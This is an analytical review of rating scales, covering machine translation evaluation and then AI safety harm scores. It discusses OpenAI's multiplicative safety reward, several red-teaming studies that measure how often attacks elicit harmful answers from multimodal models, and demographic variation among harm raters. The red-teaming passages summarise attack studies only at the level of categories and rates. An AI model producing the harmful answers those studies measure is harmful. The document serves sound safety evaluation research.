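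*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) reports a partial check, in which professional translators re-rated part of the English-to-Japanese data from the 2025 evaluation. In the official results, the human translation came first with 89.2, significantly ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with 85.8. When the new translators saw one translation at a time, Gemini came first with 80.4 and the human translation came fifth of ten with 75.5. By the standard of stable ranking probability, the second evaluation fails to confirm the first. The second evaluation covered fewer texts and used more detailed guidelines, so it was not an exact repetition, but the change was still larger than the official results would have led a reader to expect.

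The experiment tested contrastive ESA, which shows several translations of the same document side by side, so the same annotator scores all the translations on one screen. Showing three translations at a time instead of one reduced the average time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds and the average difference between two annotators' scores from 20 to 17 points. The human translation rose to third place, so the display also affected the ranking.

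Zouhar and colleagues also report greater stability, but their evidence is thin. They measure stability as Kendall's tau between the system ranking from part of the data and the ranking from all of it. Tau was 0.802 with one translation on screen, 0.786 with two, 0.813 with three and 0.797 with four. In a smaller test of the new guidelines alone, it was 0.962, against 0.964 for standard ESA, although they claim an improvement. The measure also cannot show whether a new group of annotators would produce the same ranking, because the full data includes the partial data.

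*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) judges protocols by how many groups of systems they can separate. WMT's ESA scores separate the paper's eight systems into only two groups, one containing seven of them. The paper's own ESA evaluation separates them into six groups, and its new protocol, RATE, separates them into seven. Finer distinctions are useful only if they recur, and the paper notes that the systems' rankings are inconsistent across protocols and measures.

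RATE has five severity levels, so comparing it with MQM requires another conversion. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) counts levels 2 and 3 as minor and levels 4 and 5 as major, and leaves out level 1. If minor errors have a weight of 1 and major errors a weight of 5, moving an error from level 3 to level 4 multiplies its penalty by five, but moving it from 2 to 3 or from 4 to 5 leaves the penalty the same.

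For the 2026 round, WMT (2026) has adopted contrastive ESA. People will evaluate all systems, but the organisers will gradually sample the weaker ones less often, which puts more ratings where the order is hardest to establish. A simple average could then compare systems on different documents, unless the analysis restricts each comparison to the documents that both systems share. Strong systems may also appear beside stronger competitors as the evaluation proceeds, and Zouhar and colleagues found that a better translation on the same screen has a very small but consistent effect on a score.

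## Harm scores as a training signal and as a ranking of models

Severity weights determine how much a serious translation error counts against an otherwise good system. Safety training similarly has to weigh a harmful detail against an otherwise helpful answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI multiplied a helpfulness grade by a safety grade when training GPT-5. OpenAI had trained earlier models to either comply or refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. Safe-completion training grades the answer instead, so a model can explain a dangerous topic in general terms and leave out the operational detail.

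### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

During training, two reward models grade each response from 0 to 1. The safety grade s is 1 if the response fully complies with OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and somewhere in between for a borderline or minor one. The helpfulness grade h is high if the response does what the user asked, or if it declines with clear reasons and offers useful alternatives. The reward is

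r = h × s.

A response with s = 0 scores 0, however helpful it is. If OpenAI had averaged the two grades instead, a fully helpful but fully unsafe response would score 0.5, the same as a fully safe but useless one.

Because helpfulness is multiplied by safety, the intermediate safety grades need the right values as well as the right order. Suppose a detailed answer with a borderline violation has a helpfulness of 0.9, and a safe answer that only offers alternatives has a helpfulness of 0.6. If the borderline violation gets a safety grade of 0.5, the detailed answer scores 0.45 and the safe one wins. If it gets 0.7, the detailed answer scores 0.63 and wins. The order of the safety levels is the same in both cases, but training pushes the model in opposite directions. The two answers tie when the grade is 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. Multiplying all safety grades by a positive constant would not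 change which answer wins, but adding a constant could. The grades therefore need a true zero and meaningful ratios, which is a stronger requirement than equal steps. Yuan and colleagues do not give the values of the intermediate grades, so readers cannot tell how much helpfulness makes up for a borderline violation.

The zero point matters too, because a definite violation and a safe but useless answer both earn 0. Suppose the safety grader's judgement of a detailed answer with h = 1 is uncertain, with a 30 per cent chance of a reward of 0 and a 70 per cent chance of 1. The average reward is 0.7, higher than the 0.6 for offering alternatives, so training favours taking the risk. If a definite violation earned −1, the average would fall to 0.4 and training would favour offering alternatives. A scale that stops at 0 also cannot penalise a catastrophic answer more than any other definite violation.

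### What an average safety score hides

OpenAI also had outside reviewers judge pairs of responses to 2,000 ChatGPT prompts related to illicit behaviour, with three to five reviewers for each pair. They rated the safety of each response as 0 (unsafe), 1 (borderline unsafe), 2 (borderline safe) or 3 (safe), using their own judgement instead of OpenAI's policy. They also chose the more helpful response or declared a tie. Some pairs compared GPT-5 with o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had trained to refuse, and others compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training.

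| Model | Average safety | Ratings of 2 or 3 (%) | More helpful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental, refusal training | 2.51 | 87 | 30 |
| Experimental, safe-completion | 2.57 | 90 | 53 |
| o3 | 2.46 | 85 | 32 |
| GPT-5 | 2.59 | 90 | 56 |

Two very different models can have the same average on this scale. If half of a model's answers get a 1 and half get a 2, the average is 1.5 and every answer is borderline. If half get a 0 and half get a 3, the average is also 1.5, but half the answers are fully unsafe. The share of answers rated 2 or 3 is 50 per cent for both models, so it doesn't distinguish them either, but the share rated 0 does, since it is zero for the first and 50 per cent for the second.

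Yuan and colleagues report that the share of 0s fell by 33 per cent in the experimental comparison and by half from o3 to GPT-5. Together with the averages, the second figure implies that, apart from rounding, GPT-5 has a larger share of ratings than o3 at or above every cut-off, so no recoding that keeps the levels in order would reverse their ranking. On the codes 0 to 3, the average equals the share of ratings at 1 or above, plus the share at 2 or above, plus the share at 3. It rose by 0.128 from o3 to GPT-5, and the share at 2 or above accounts for 0.05 of that. At most 15 per cent of o3's ratings were 0s, so halving that share added at most 0.075 to the share at 1 or above. That leaves a rise of at least 0.003 in the share of 3s.

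An AI grader also sorted unsafe answers into four levels of harm. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. These percentages leave out safe answers, so they can fall without a model becoming safer. If a model gives ten unsafe answers, five of them highly harmful, and a new version adds ten mildly harmful ones, the highly harmful share falls from 50 to 25 per cent. This does not explain the biology result, because GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe answers there. But it could affect the results for the experimental safe-completion model, which did slightly worse than its counterpart on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think its additional failures were mostly mild.

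### Five levels of harm and eight models

Other researchers use human harm ratings to rank models from different companies. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), Van Doren and Ford had 26 red teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave) write 726 prompts about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Half the prompts combined text with an image, and the rest were text-only versions of the same attacks. Four models answered each prompt once, and 17 other people rated the answers without knowing which model had written them.

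The scale ran from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("extremely harmful"). A 2 meant a minor, negligible impact, and a 3 meant noticeable but manageable harm. Raters gave refusals a 1 and separately marked those in which the model declined to engage at all. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, repeated the study with a newer model from each company and 12 raters. The two studies produced 82,256 ratings, about 16 for each answer in the first and 12 in the second.

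The next table pairs each older model with its successor and gives percentages of each model's ratings. Everything except Krippendorff's alpha, in the last column, comes from the published counts.

| Model | Flat refusals | 2 or higher | 3 or higher | 5 | 2 or higher, without refusals | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 12.9 | 10.7 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 12.2 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.4 | 19.1 | 8.2 | 1.5 | 19.4 | 0.36 |
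| GPT-4o | 62.8 | 19.2 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 51.8 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 | 0.4 | 26.6 | 12.7 | 1.4 | 26.7 | 0.28 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 31.1 | 38.6 | 30.9 | 12.7 | 56.1 | 0.86 |
| Qwen Omni | 40.0 | 33.9 | 26.9 | 8.7 | 56.5 | 0.91 |
| Pixtral 12B | 2.1 | 62.4 | 53.4 | 22.5 | 63.7 | 0.69 |
| Pixtral Large | 0.8 | 54.9 | 43.4 | 13.6 | 55.4 | 0.62 |

Both studies rank the models by attack success rate, which they define as the share of ratings at 2 or higher. Within each study, Claude is the least harmful, followed by GPT, Qwen and Pixtral. The order of the older models is the same at every cut-off, and the order of the newer ones changes only at level 5, where GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are a tenth of a point apart. The ranking within each study hardly depends on how the levels are coded, as long as refusals count as harmless.

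Comparisons between generations are much less reliable. Ford and colleagues report that GPT became more vulnerable, because its attack success rate rose by about 7 points. But the share of ratings at 3 or higher fell from 15.2 to 12.7 per cent, and the share of 5s fell from 5.2 to 1.4 per cent. GPT-5 gave more answers that raters considered mildly harmful and fewer they considered seriously harmful. One would expect this pattern from safe-completion training, which replaces flat refusals with partial answers, but the study cannot isolate the effect of any one training method. Whether GPT-5 is an improvement depends on whether mild harm should count as a successful attack.

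A different set of raters could also account for some of the change. The analysis of refusals lists 29 raters in total, which is the sum of the two groups of 17 and 12, so apparently nobody judged both generations. If the second group was quicker to call an answer mildly harmful, all four newer models would look worse. Ford and colleagues fit an ordered logit with a term for each prompt and each rater, but with no raters in common, the comparison between generations depends on assuming that the two groups were equally strict on average. As a result, the standard error is 0.24 for the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5, compared with 0.06 or 0.07 for differences between GPT-4o and the other older models. Averaged over prompts with and without images, GPT-5 comes out about 0.35 more harmful on the underlying scale, which is only about one and a half standard errors.

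Because the two sets of ratings had no raters in common, the change in how GPT responds to images is better evidence than the overall change. GPT's attack success rate rose from 9 to 27 per cent on prompts with images but fell from 30 to 26 per cent on text-only prompts, whereas a uniformly stricter group of raters would have raised both rates.

### Counting refusals

The treatment of refusals affects the GPT comparison even more. About 63 per cent of GPT-4o's ratings marked a flat refusal, compared with 0.4 per cent of GPT-5's. When refusals are excluded, 51.8 per cent of GPT-4o's ratings are 2 or higher, compared with 26.7 per cent of GPT-5's. GPT-5 then looks much safer than GPT-4o, whereas it looked less safe when refusals counted as harmless. Excluding refusals also moves Qwen Omni from well ahead of Pixtral Large to slightly behind it.

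Refusals should be counted when measuring how often an attack produces harm, because a refusal prevents the harm, but left out when measuring how safely a model answers when it does engage. Because models refuse different prompts, leaving refusals out means comparing the models on different sets of prompts. Van Doren and Ford recommend reporting both the harmfulness of engaged answers and how often a model engages.

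Ford and colleagues attribute Claude's low harm scores to high refusal rates, but their own counts show that GPT-4o and Qwen VL Plus refused far more often than Claude Sonnet 3.5. Claude also remains the least harmful in both generations when refusals are excluded.

The level of harm seems to explain the low agreement on Claude better than refusals do, which is the cause Van Doren and Ford give. Overall agreement in their study was about 0.80, and GPT-4o had the highest agreement of any model although it refused almost five times as often as Claude. Of the ratings at 2 or higher, 2s made up between 46 and 57 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and between 14 and 21 per cent for the other five models. Raters disagreed most often about whether an answer deserved a 1 or a 2, and the cut-off for the attack success rate falls between those two scores. For the safest models,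 the attack success rate therefore depends mostly on the judgement about which raters agree least.

### Agreement on order without agreement on level

People who disagree about how harmful something is can still agree on how it ranks against other things. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) provides a clear example. It presents a taxonomy of twelve kinds of harm to people with disabilities, including stereotyping, pity and dangerous advice, with 175 prompts to test for them. Four annotators, who between them had experience of several kinds of disability, rated each prompt's harmfulness from 1 to 5. They also rated its severity as mild, moderate or severe in each of three respects: how urgently it called for a response, its legal consequences and the harm to a person.

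Agreement on the three severity ratings was only 0.43 to 0.56. On the five-point harm scale it was 0.63, and the annotators' median ratings ranged from 2 to 4. Yet the annotators' rankings of the twelve categories by harm rating correlated at 0.99. Swapping two neighbours in a list of twelve lowers a perfect rank correlation to 0.993, so the rankings were almost identical. Kim and colleagues also report that each annotator's highest-rated categories matched their own disability experience, which is hard to reconcile with such similar rankings unless the matches involve very small differences.

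Annotators who differ in strictness can disagree on every grade and still rank prompts in the same order, as when one grades three prompts 1, 2 and 3 and a stricter one grades them 3, 4 and 5. Averaging over the 10 to 32 prompts in each category also partly cancels out an annotator's inconsistencies on single prompts. Category rankings can therefore have a correlation of 0.99 even when annotators disagree a good deal about individual prompts.

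Applying a cut-off makes the annotators disagree again. If "harmful" means a score of 3 or higher, the lenient annotator counts one of the three prompts as harmful and the stricter one counts all three, so they report rates of 33 and 100 per cent. The stricter annotator's results also no longer rank the prompts, because all three get the same label.

The choice of cut-off can reverse the ranking of two models. GPT-5 has a larger share of ratings at 2 or higher than GPT-4o, but a smaller share at 3 or higher. If a more lenient panel gave a 1 to everything the original raters called mildly harmful, its share of ratings at 2 or higher would equal the original share at 3 or higher, so it would find GPT-4o more harmful. The two panels would then rank the models in opposite orders without disagreeing about which of two answers is worse. This cannot happen if one model's share is at least as high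 as the other's at every cut-off, provided that each panel applies its own thresholds consistently to both models.

Two models can also have nearly the same average harm score but different shares of answers above a cut-off. In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had 17 pairs of students rate three small models' answers to 984 prompts. The students gave harmless answers a 0 and ranked the harmful ones from 1 (least harmful) to 3. Mistral and MPT had almost the same average, 1.013 and 1.014, but 58 per cent of Mistral's answers were harmful and 61 per cent of MPT's. The averages were close because Mistral's answer was more often ranked the most harmful when all three were harmful. The standard errors are about 1.6 percentage points, so the gap between the two shares could be due to chance. The scores are also hard to average, because a 1 can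 mean the mildest of three harmful answers or the only harmful one.

### What settling disputes did to the harm rate

In DisaBench, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4 each answered all 175 prompts. Two annotators labelled each answer either harmful or safe, without using DisaBench's graded scales. They disagreed on 143 of the 525 answers, and a fifth person, who had experience in red teaming, decided these cases.

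| Answers included | Llama 4 Maverick | Grok-3 | Phi-4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those on which both annotators agreed | 25.8% | 17.1% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| All, with disputes settled | 32.0% | 22.9% | 16.0% | 23.6% |

The overall harm rate rose because the disputed answers were more often harmful than the others. The fifth person judged 57 of the 143 disputed answers (40 per cent) harmful. Excluding disputed answers makes a model look safer, because it removes many borderline answers but keeps all those that nobody objected to.

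Settling the disputes raised all three models' rates by about 6 points, so their order did not change. The order is still not very certain, because with 175 answers per model, each rate has a standard error of about 3 points. The 7-point gap between Grok-3 and Phi-4 could easily be much smaller or larger with other prompts.

The rate depends heavily on the rule for disputes. For all 525 answers, it would be 12.8 per cent if an answer counted as harmful only when both annotators said so, and 40 per cent if one annotator's objection were enough. The adjudicator, a fifth person, had no personal experience of disability and, according to Kim and colleagues, flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose experience matched the harm in question. A different adjudicator could therefore have produced a rate well above 23.6 per cent from the same answers.

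### Estimating the chance of passing a cut-off

Most of these evaluations score one answer per prompt. A developer may also want to know how likely a model is to give a very harmful answer if many people send it the same prompt. The developer can run the prompt repeatedly and count the answers that reach the cut-off, but with few runs the count is often zero even when the risk is substantial.

Kher and colleagues show how an ordered probit can get more out of a few ratings. The score x, here for harm, belongs to the prompt, and repeated answers to that prompt vary around it. The chance of an answer at level k or higher is then

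P(grade ≥ k) = 1 − Φ(t(k−1) − x).

The analyst starts with a prior distribution for x, which describes how plausible each value is before any ratings are seen. For each value of x on a fine grid, the analyst multiplies the prior probability by the probabilities of the observed grades at that value, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives the posterior distribution, and averaging P(grade ≥ k) over it gives the estimated chance of reaching the cut-off.

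This example uses thresholds at 0, 1, 2 and 3 and a standard normal prior. Three answers to one prompt all get a 1, and three answers to another all get a 3. The table gives the estimated chance that the next answer to each prompt will get a 4 or higher.

| Grades so far | Observed share at 4 or higher | Estimate from pass or fail only | Ordered probit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0% | 12.5% | 0.6% |
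| 3, 3, 3 | 0% | 12.5% | 21% |

The pass-or-fail estimate adds half an imaginary answer on each side of the cut-off, a common prior. It treats the two prompts alike because neither has reached level 4. The ordered probit distinguishes them because grades of 3 suggest a score close to the threshold for 4.

An evaluator can then count a prompt as risky if the chance of an answer at level 4 or higher exceeds 5 per cent, which happens when x is above 2 − 1.645, or about 0.36. The posterior probability that the prompt is risky is about 2 per cent for the first prompt and 93 per cent for the second. Adding these probabilities over a benchmark gives the expected number of risky prompts, with a measure of uncertainty that a raw count lacks.

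The gain depends on the assumption that the grades for one prompt cluster around a single score. A model violates this assumption if it sometimes refuses a prompt flatly and sometimes complies in full. If half of the answers get a 1 and half get a 5, the best-fitting score with these thresholds is 1.5, halfway between the outer thresholds. The ordered probit then puts the chance of a 5 at about 7 per cent, although the true chance is 50 per cent. More ratings don't correct the error, because they only narrow the posterior distribution around the same wrong score.

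Kher and colleagues encountered this problem in a simulation with helpfulness scores from two AI judges. They estimated how many of 100 responses a judge would rate 5 more than three quarters of the time, and at each step chose the response whose next rating was expected to reduce the uncertainty most. For some responses, one judge's scores had peaks at both ends of the scale. For this judge, the ordered probit's 90 per cent intervals contained the true number in only 13 to 23 per cent of runs. The intervals from a model that estimates the share of each level separately, ignoring their order, contained it in 98 to 100 per cent of runs. For any single cut-off, this second model gives the same result as a pass-or-fail analysis, so it would not distinguish the two prompts in the example above.

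Harm grades can realistically have two peaks, although the simulation did not involve harm ratings or human raters. For example, GPT-4o's ratings are mostly 1s, with more 5s than 2s. Before choosing a model, an evaluator can plot the grades for a sample of prompts and use the pass-or-fail estimate where the grades split into two groups. When several people rate the same answer, the two groups may be raters who see the harm differently, and the estimate then describes how likely a randomly chosen rater is to object.

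## Harm severity as rated by different demographic groups

When demographic groups rate harm differently, an average rating may describe none of them well. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who proposes to look for "the lynching tree" and a chatbot that cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Of 104 US raters, 61 called the exchange unsafe, 35 called it safe, and the rest were unsure. Thirty-six per cent of the 25 White raters called it unsafe, compared with 70 per cent of the 23 Black raters.

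The gap is about two and a half standard errors. But Homan and colleagues chose the example to illustrate a point, and a few gaps of this size would arise by chance among 350 conversations. Their full analysis covers 252 raters and 1,340 conversations. It uses a multilevel ordered probit, which estimates a shift for each rater and each conversation as well as the effects of race, gender, age and education. The rating levels are ordered as safe, unsure and unsafe, so the model treats doubt as a medium amount of harm.

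Race alone had no clear effect once the other characteristics were held constant, but some combinations of race and gender did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. Groups also differed in how much their ratings changed with the severity of harm. Indigenous raters had an estimated 20 per cent chance of calling a conversation unsafe if experts had graded it benign, and a 53 per cent chance if experts had graded it extreme. For White raters, the chance rose by only 11 points. The study had only ten Indigenous raters, so the estimates for that group are very uncertain.

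### Perception without a shared scale

Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, study this reaction to harm, which they call responsiveness to severity. They write V(i) for the underlying severity of item i and assume that rater j perceives

V(i, j) = f(j)(V(i)),

where f(j) is an unknown function that belongs to that rater. The more severe an item seems to the rater, the higher the chance of a grade at or above any given level. The simple threshold model has all raters perceive the same score, apart from noise. Here nothing requires two raters' perceptions to share a scale.

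Mishra and colleagues say that true severity influences every rater's judgement monotonically. Taken literally, this means that two raters never perceive a pair of items in opposite orders of severity, which is too strong an assumption for people with different values. In practice, they allow for such disagreement by defining severity in two ways, by a set of safety guidelines and by the judgement of a crowd.

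Neither kind of severity can be observed directly, so the researchers use a yes-or-no reference, U, which is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. For severity under the guidelines, U is the verdict of trained raters. For severity as judged by the crowd, U comes from the grades given by everyone outside the group under study. These grades run from 0 to 4, so the researchers convert them to 0 or 1 using each of the four boundaries between grades in turn as the cutoff, then average the results.

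They then test two properties:

- A higher grade should mean a higher chance of a violation, so P(U = 1 | grade = s) should rise with s.
- Grades should separate violations from other items, so P(grade ≥ s | U = 1) should be at least P(grade ≥ s | U = 0) at every s. In other words, the grades of violations should stochastically dominate the rest.

The first property implies the second, because if the chance of a violation rises with the grade, violations become steadily more common relative to other items as the grade rises. But the second can hold without the first. For example, if a rater uses three grades equally often and the violation rates from the lowest grade to the highest are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.6, the grades still separate violations from other items, but an item with the top grade is less likely to be a violation than one with the middle grade. The two scores measure how strongly each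 property holds.

### The ordering score

Mishra and colleagues call their score for the first property monotonic precision area. Write p(s) for the violation rate among items with grade s. Each grade s gets the value

Y(s) = the sum over i < s of [p(s) − the highest rate among grades 0 to i].

For example, a scale with three levels, numbered 0 to 2, might have violation rates of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8. The lowest level has nothing below it, so Y(0) = 0. For the middle level, Y(1) = 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, and for the top level, Y(2) = (0.8 − 0.1) + (0.8 − 0.4) = 1.1. These sum to 1.4, and the largest possible sum for three levels is 2, so the score is 1.4/2 = 0.7.

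If the top two rates were swapped, Y(1) would be 0.7, Y(2) would be (0.4 − 0.1) + (0.4 − 0.8) = −0.1, and the score would fall to 0.3. Comparing each rate with the highest one so far penalises a grade that signals less danger than a lower grade did. A negative total counts as 0.

If the rates never fall from one grade to the next, the sum adds up the differences in rate between all pairs of grades. It is largest when the lower half of the grades have a rate of 0 and the upper half a rate of 1. With K + 1 grades, the maximum is (K + 1)/2 rounded up, times (K + 1)/2 rounded down, which is 2 × 1 = 2 for three grades and 3 × 2 = 6 for five.

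With this choice of maximum, a rater on a five-level scale whose violation rates rise evenly through 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 scores only 5/6, or 0.83. A rater with rates of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1 scores a perfect 1, although the developer learns no more about violations from these five grades than from a yes or no. A third rater who uses only the grades 0 and 4, and is always right, scores just 0.17 because the formula gives no credit for unused grades. A low ordering score can therefore come from how a rater uses the scale as well as from a different perception of harm.

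### The separation score

For the second property, Mishra and colleagues use what they call weighted recall area. For each grade, they multiply the share of violations with exactly that grade by the share of other items with a lower grade, then add up the products:

separation = the sum over s of P(grade = s | U = 1) × P(grade < s | U = 0).

This is the chance that a randomly chosen violation has a higher grade than a randomly chosen item that is not a violation. Suppose the rater with rates of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 gives each grade to 100 items. There are then 130 violations, with 10, 40 and 80 at the three grades, and 170 other items, with 90, 60 and 20. The score is

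(40/130) × (90/170) + (80/130) × (150/170) = 0.71.

The area under the ROC curve, a common measure, is the same chance but with a tie counted as half a success, which gives 0.82 here. The separation score gives ties no credit, as does the loss for OPRM. This is the only difference between the two measures, so their similar results in the study are unsurprising. The separation score also has no fixed value for guessing. Picking evenly and at random among five grades scores 0.40, and giving every item the same grade scores 0.

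Mishra and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the two scores a and b, 2ab/(a + b), which is low if either score is low.

### What rank correlation misses

The ordering score adds more new information. Suppose half the items in a set are violations. One rater uses the grades 0 to 4 equally often, and the violation rates among items with those grades are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, respectively. Another rater gives half of the items a 0, and 0.18 of these are violations. This rater assigns the grades 1 to 4 at random to the rest, and the violation rate is 0.82 at each of those four grades.

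| Measure | Rater whose rates rise steadily | Rater who assigns 1 to 4 at random |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau, corrected for ties | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Separation score | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Ordering score | 0.67 | 0.43 |

Kendall's tau is slightly higher for the second rater, even though that rater's 4s do not indicate more severe harm than their 1s. A developer who trained a reward model to treat those 4s as worse than the 1s would be training it on noise, and only the ordering score clearly shows this problem.

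Mishra and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 30 artificial raters and 1,000 items. When raters gave severe items random grades above 0 and everything else a 0, the ordering score dropped sharply while the other measures barely changed. When raters instead lowered some of their grades, the ordering score stayed about the same and the other measures fell.

### Images and online comments

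They applied both scores to two public datasets. The first, DIVE, comes from *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025). It contains 1,000 AI-generated images with their prompts, and the main analysis uses 637 raters in 30 groups that combine gender, age and ethnicity. Each rater graded about 50 images on a scale from "not at all harmful" to "completely harmful".

The form asked raters separately how harmful they found an image and how harmful others would find it. The group differences varied in size between the two questions. When a Black and a White rater gave different grades for harm to themselves, the probability that the Black rater's grade was higher was 0.57, compared with 0.53 for harm to others.

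Five trained raters had already judged every image as safe or unsafe under a set of guidelines. Rastogi and colleagues deliberately favoured images on which these raters and the person who submitted the image were split. This makes the dataset good for studying disagreement, but makes the trained raters' judgments a less certain reference than they would be for ordinary images.

The second dataset, from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021), contains 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five of the 17,280 US participants graded each comment from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic", and there was some disagreement on 85 per cent of comments. Mishra and colleagues grouped these raters by age, sexuality and the importance of religion in their lives.

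On the images, Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest ordering scores against the expert guidelines, but their separation scores were similar to those of other groups. For East Asian raters as a whole, the violation rate did not rise consistently between grades 1 and 3. Black groups had the lowest scores on both ordering and separation when measured against the crowd's judgement.

The comments had only a crowd reference. Groups for whom religion was important had lower ordering scores, as did LGBTQ+ groups, while raters aged 18 to 24 had the highest combined scores. Kumar and colleagues had already found that LGBTQ+ participants had 1.64 times the odds of rating a comment toxic, other factors being equal. The low ordering scores of LGBTQ+ groups mean that their higher grades also corresponded less closely to what other people considered toxic.

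### Why the reference decides who scores lowest

Changing the reference changes the violation rate at each grade, even though the group's grades stay the same. Suppose a group gives images with ethnic stereotypes a 3 and images with nudity a 1. If the reference is guidelines that are strict about nudity and lax about stereotypes, the violation rate might be 0.8 at grade 1 and 0.2 at grade 3, and the group would seem to give higher grades to less harmful images. If the reference is a crowd that minds stereotypes more than nudity, the rates could be 0.2 and 0.8, and the same grades would seem to increase with harm.

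The crowd's view in turn depends on who is recruited. Rastogi and colleagues recruited similar numbers from five ethnic groups. When Mishra and colleagues evaluate one of the six Black groups, they compare it with the other 29 groups, only five of which are Black. A minority with a different view of harm tends to score low in this comparison, even if all its members grade carefully. Another group could come last if the mix of raters were different.

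Agreement within a group helps distinguish a shared view from noise. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, Black raters scored 0.257 among themselves and 0.230 with everyone else. This difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests. East Asian raters scored 0.233 among themselves and 0.237 with others, and Latinx raters 0.245 and 0.247. The low scores of Black groups against the crowd therefore probably reflect a view that Black raters share to some extent. The low scores of the other two groups against the guidelines show no similar sign of a distinct shared view. However, all these agreement levels are low, so most disagreement is between individuals, including members of the same group.

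The results also depend on the kind of harm. These are the ordering scores against the expert guidelines for each ethnicity as a whole:

| Ethnicity | Sexual images | Violent images | Biased images |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Black | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| South Asian | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| East Asian | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Latinx | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Latinx raters come last only for sexual images, so their low overall score does not show that they respond less to harm in general. Mishra and colleagues give confidence intervals within ±0.01 for all these figures, which seems too narrow given that the dataset has only 250 violent images. If one grade covers 50 of them, a violation rate of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.06 with one expert verdict per image, and somewhat less with five. The smaller gaps in the table may well be noise.

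Black groups scored lowest against the crowd but not against the guidelines. Mishra and colleagues suggest this is because the guidelines comprehensively cover harms to historically marginalised groups. The evidence for this is mixed. Rastogi and colleagues describe Black raters as closer to the trained raters on bias, but they also found that the trained raters missed many biased images that the wider pool considered harmful. On biased images, Black raters scored less than 0.01 higher than White raters on ordering, and lower on separation (0.48 against 0.51). Nobody recorded the trained raters' own demographics, so the effect of the guidelines cannot be separated from that of the people who applied them.

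### Graded response models

The main alternative is to put all items on one scale. A graded response model is an ordered logit in which each rater has their own thresholds and their own slope:

P(grade ≥ k) = σ(a(j) × [θ(i) − t(j, k)]).

Here θ(i) is the severity of item i, which is the same for every rater, and t(j, k) is rater j's threshold for grade k. The slope a(j), called discrimination, measures how closely rater j's grades follow θ(i). When an item is one point above the threshold for a grade, a rater with a slope of 2 gives that grade or higher 88 per cent of the time, and a rater with a slope of 0.2 does so 55 per cent of the time.

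Mishra and colleagues object that such a model puts everyone's perception on one scale and treats real differences of view as misfit, the gap between the grades it predicts and the grades people gave. A rater who consistently minds stereotypes more than nudity, in a pool that mostly has the opposite view, would get a slope near zero or below it, and a slope near zero would also describe someone who grades at random. Raters with steep slopes also have more influence on the estimate of θ, so the common scale mostly reflects the people who already agree with it. In the study, the slopes tracked the separation scores closely but showed little of what the ordering scores showed.

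The case for a common scale is strongest when raters differ mainly in strictness. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, used a close relative of the graded response model on 50,070 social media comments. More than 11,000 people graded the comments on ten components of hate speech, such as insult and dehumanisation. For any two neighbouring grades, the model is

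log(P(grade k)/P(grade k − 1)) = θ − δ − α − τ(k),

where θ belongs to the comment, δ to the component, α to the rater and τ(k) to the step between the grades. A larger α means that the rater is more reluctant to give high hate grades. Because the model estimates α for each person, raters need not agree with one another. They only need to apply the grades consistently. Each participant graded six shared reference comments along with 20 others, which helps to connect the raters' scales.

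The method of Mishra and colleagues has no such correction, although it starts from the idea that every rater perceives severity differently. In DIVE, each group's score pools the grades of about 21 people who mostly judged different images. Suppose a strict member gives harmless images a 2 and violations a 3, while a lenient member gives them 0 and 1. Each separates the two kinds of image perfectly. In the pooled grades, the violation rates at grades 0 to 3 are 0, 1, 0 and 1, and the separation score falls from 1 to 0.75 if both judged equal numbers of each kind. A group whose members vary more in strictness could therefore seem less responsive to harm, even if each member responds just as well. A model with a term for each rater can correct for this if the images they grade overlap enough.

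In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) used an item response model to test directly for group differences in the hate speech data of Kennedy and colleagues. The model included terms for interactions between the raters' identities and the groups that the comments targeted. After controlling for the comments' estimated hatefulness, they found that raters were more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments about their own racial group. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) found that specialised rater pools judged some comments more toxic than a control pool did and others less toxic, so the groups differed in more than overall strictness.

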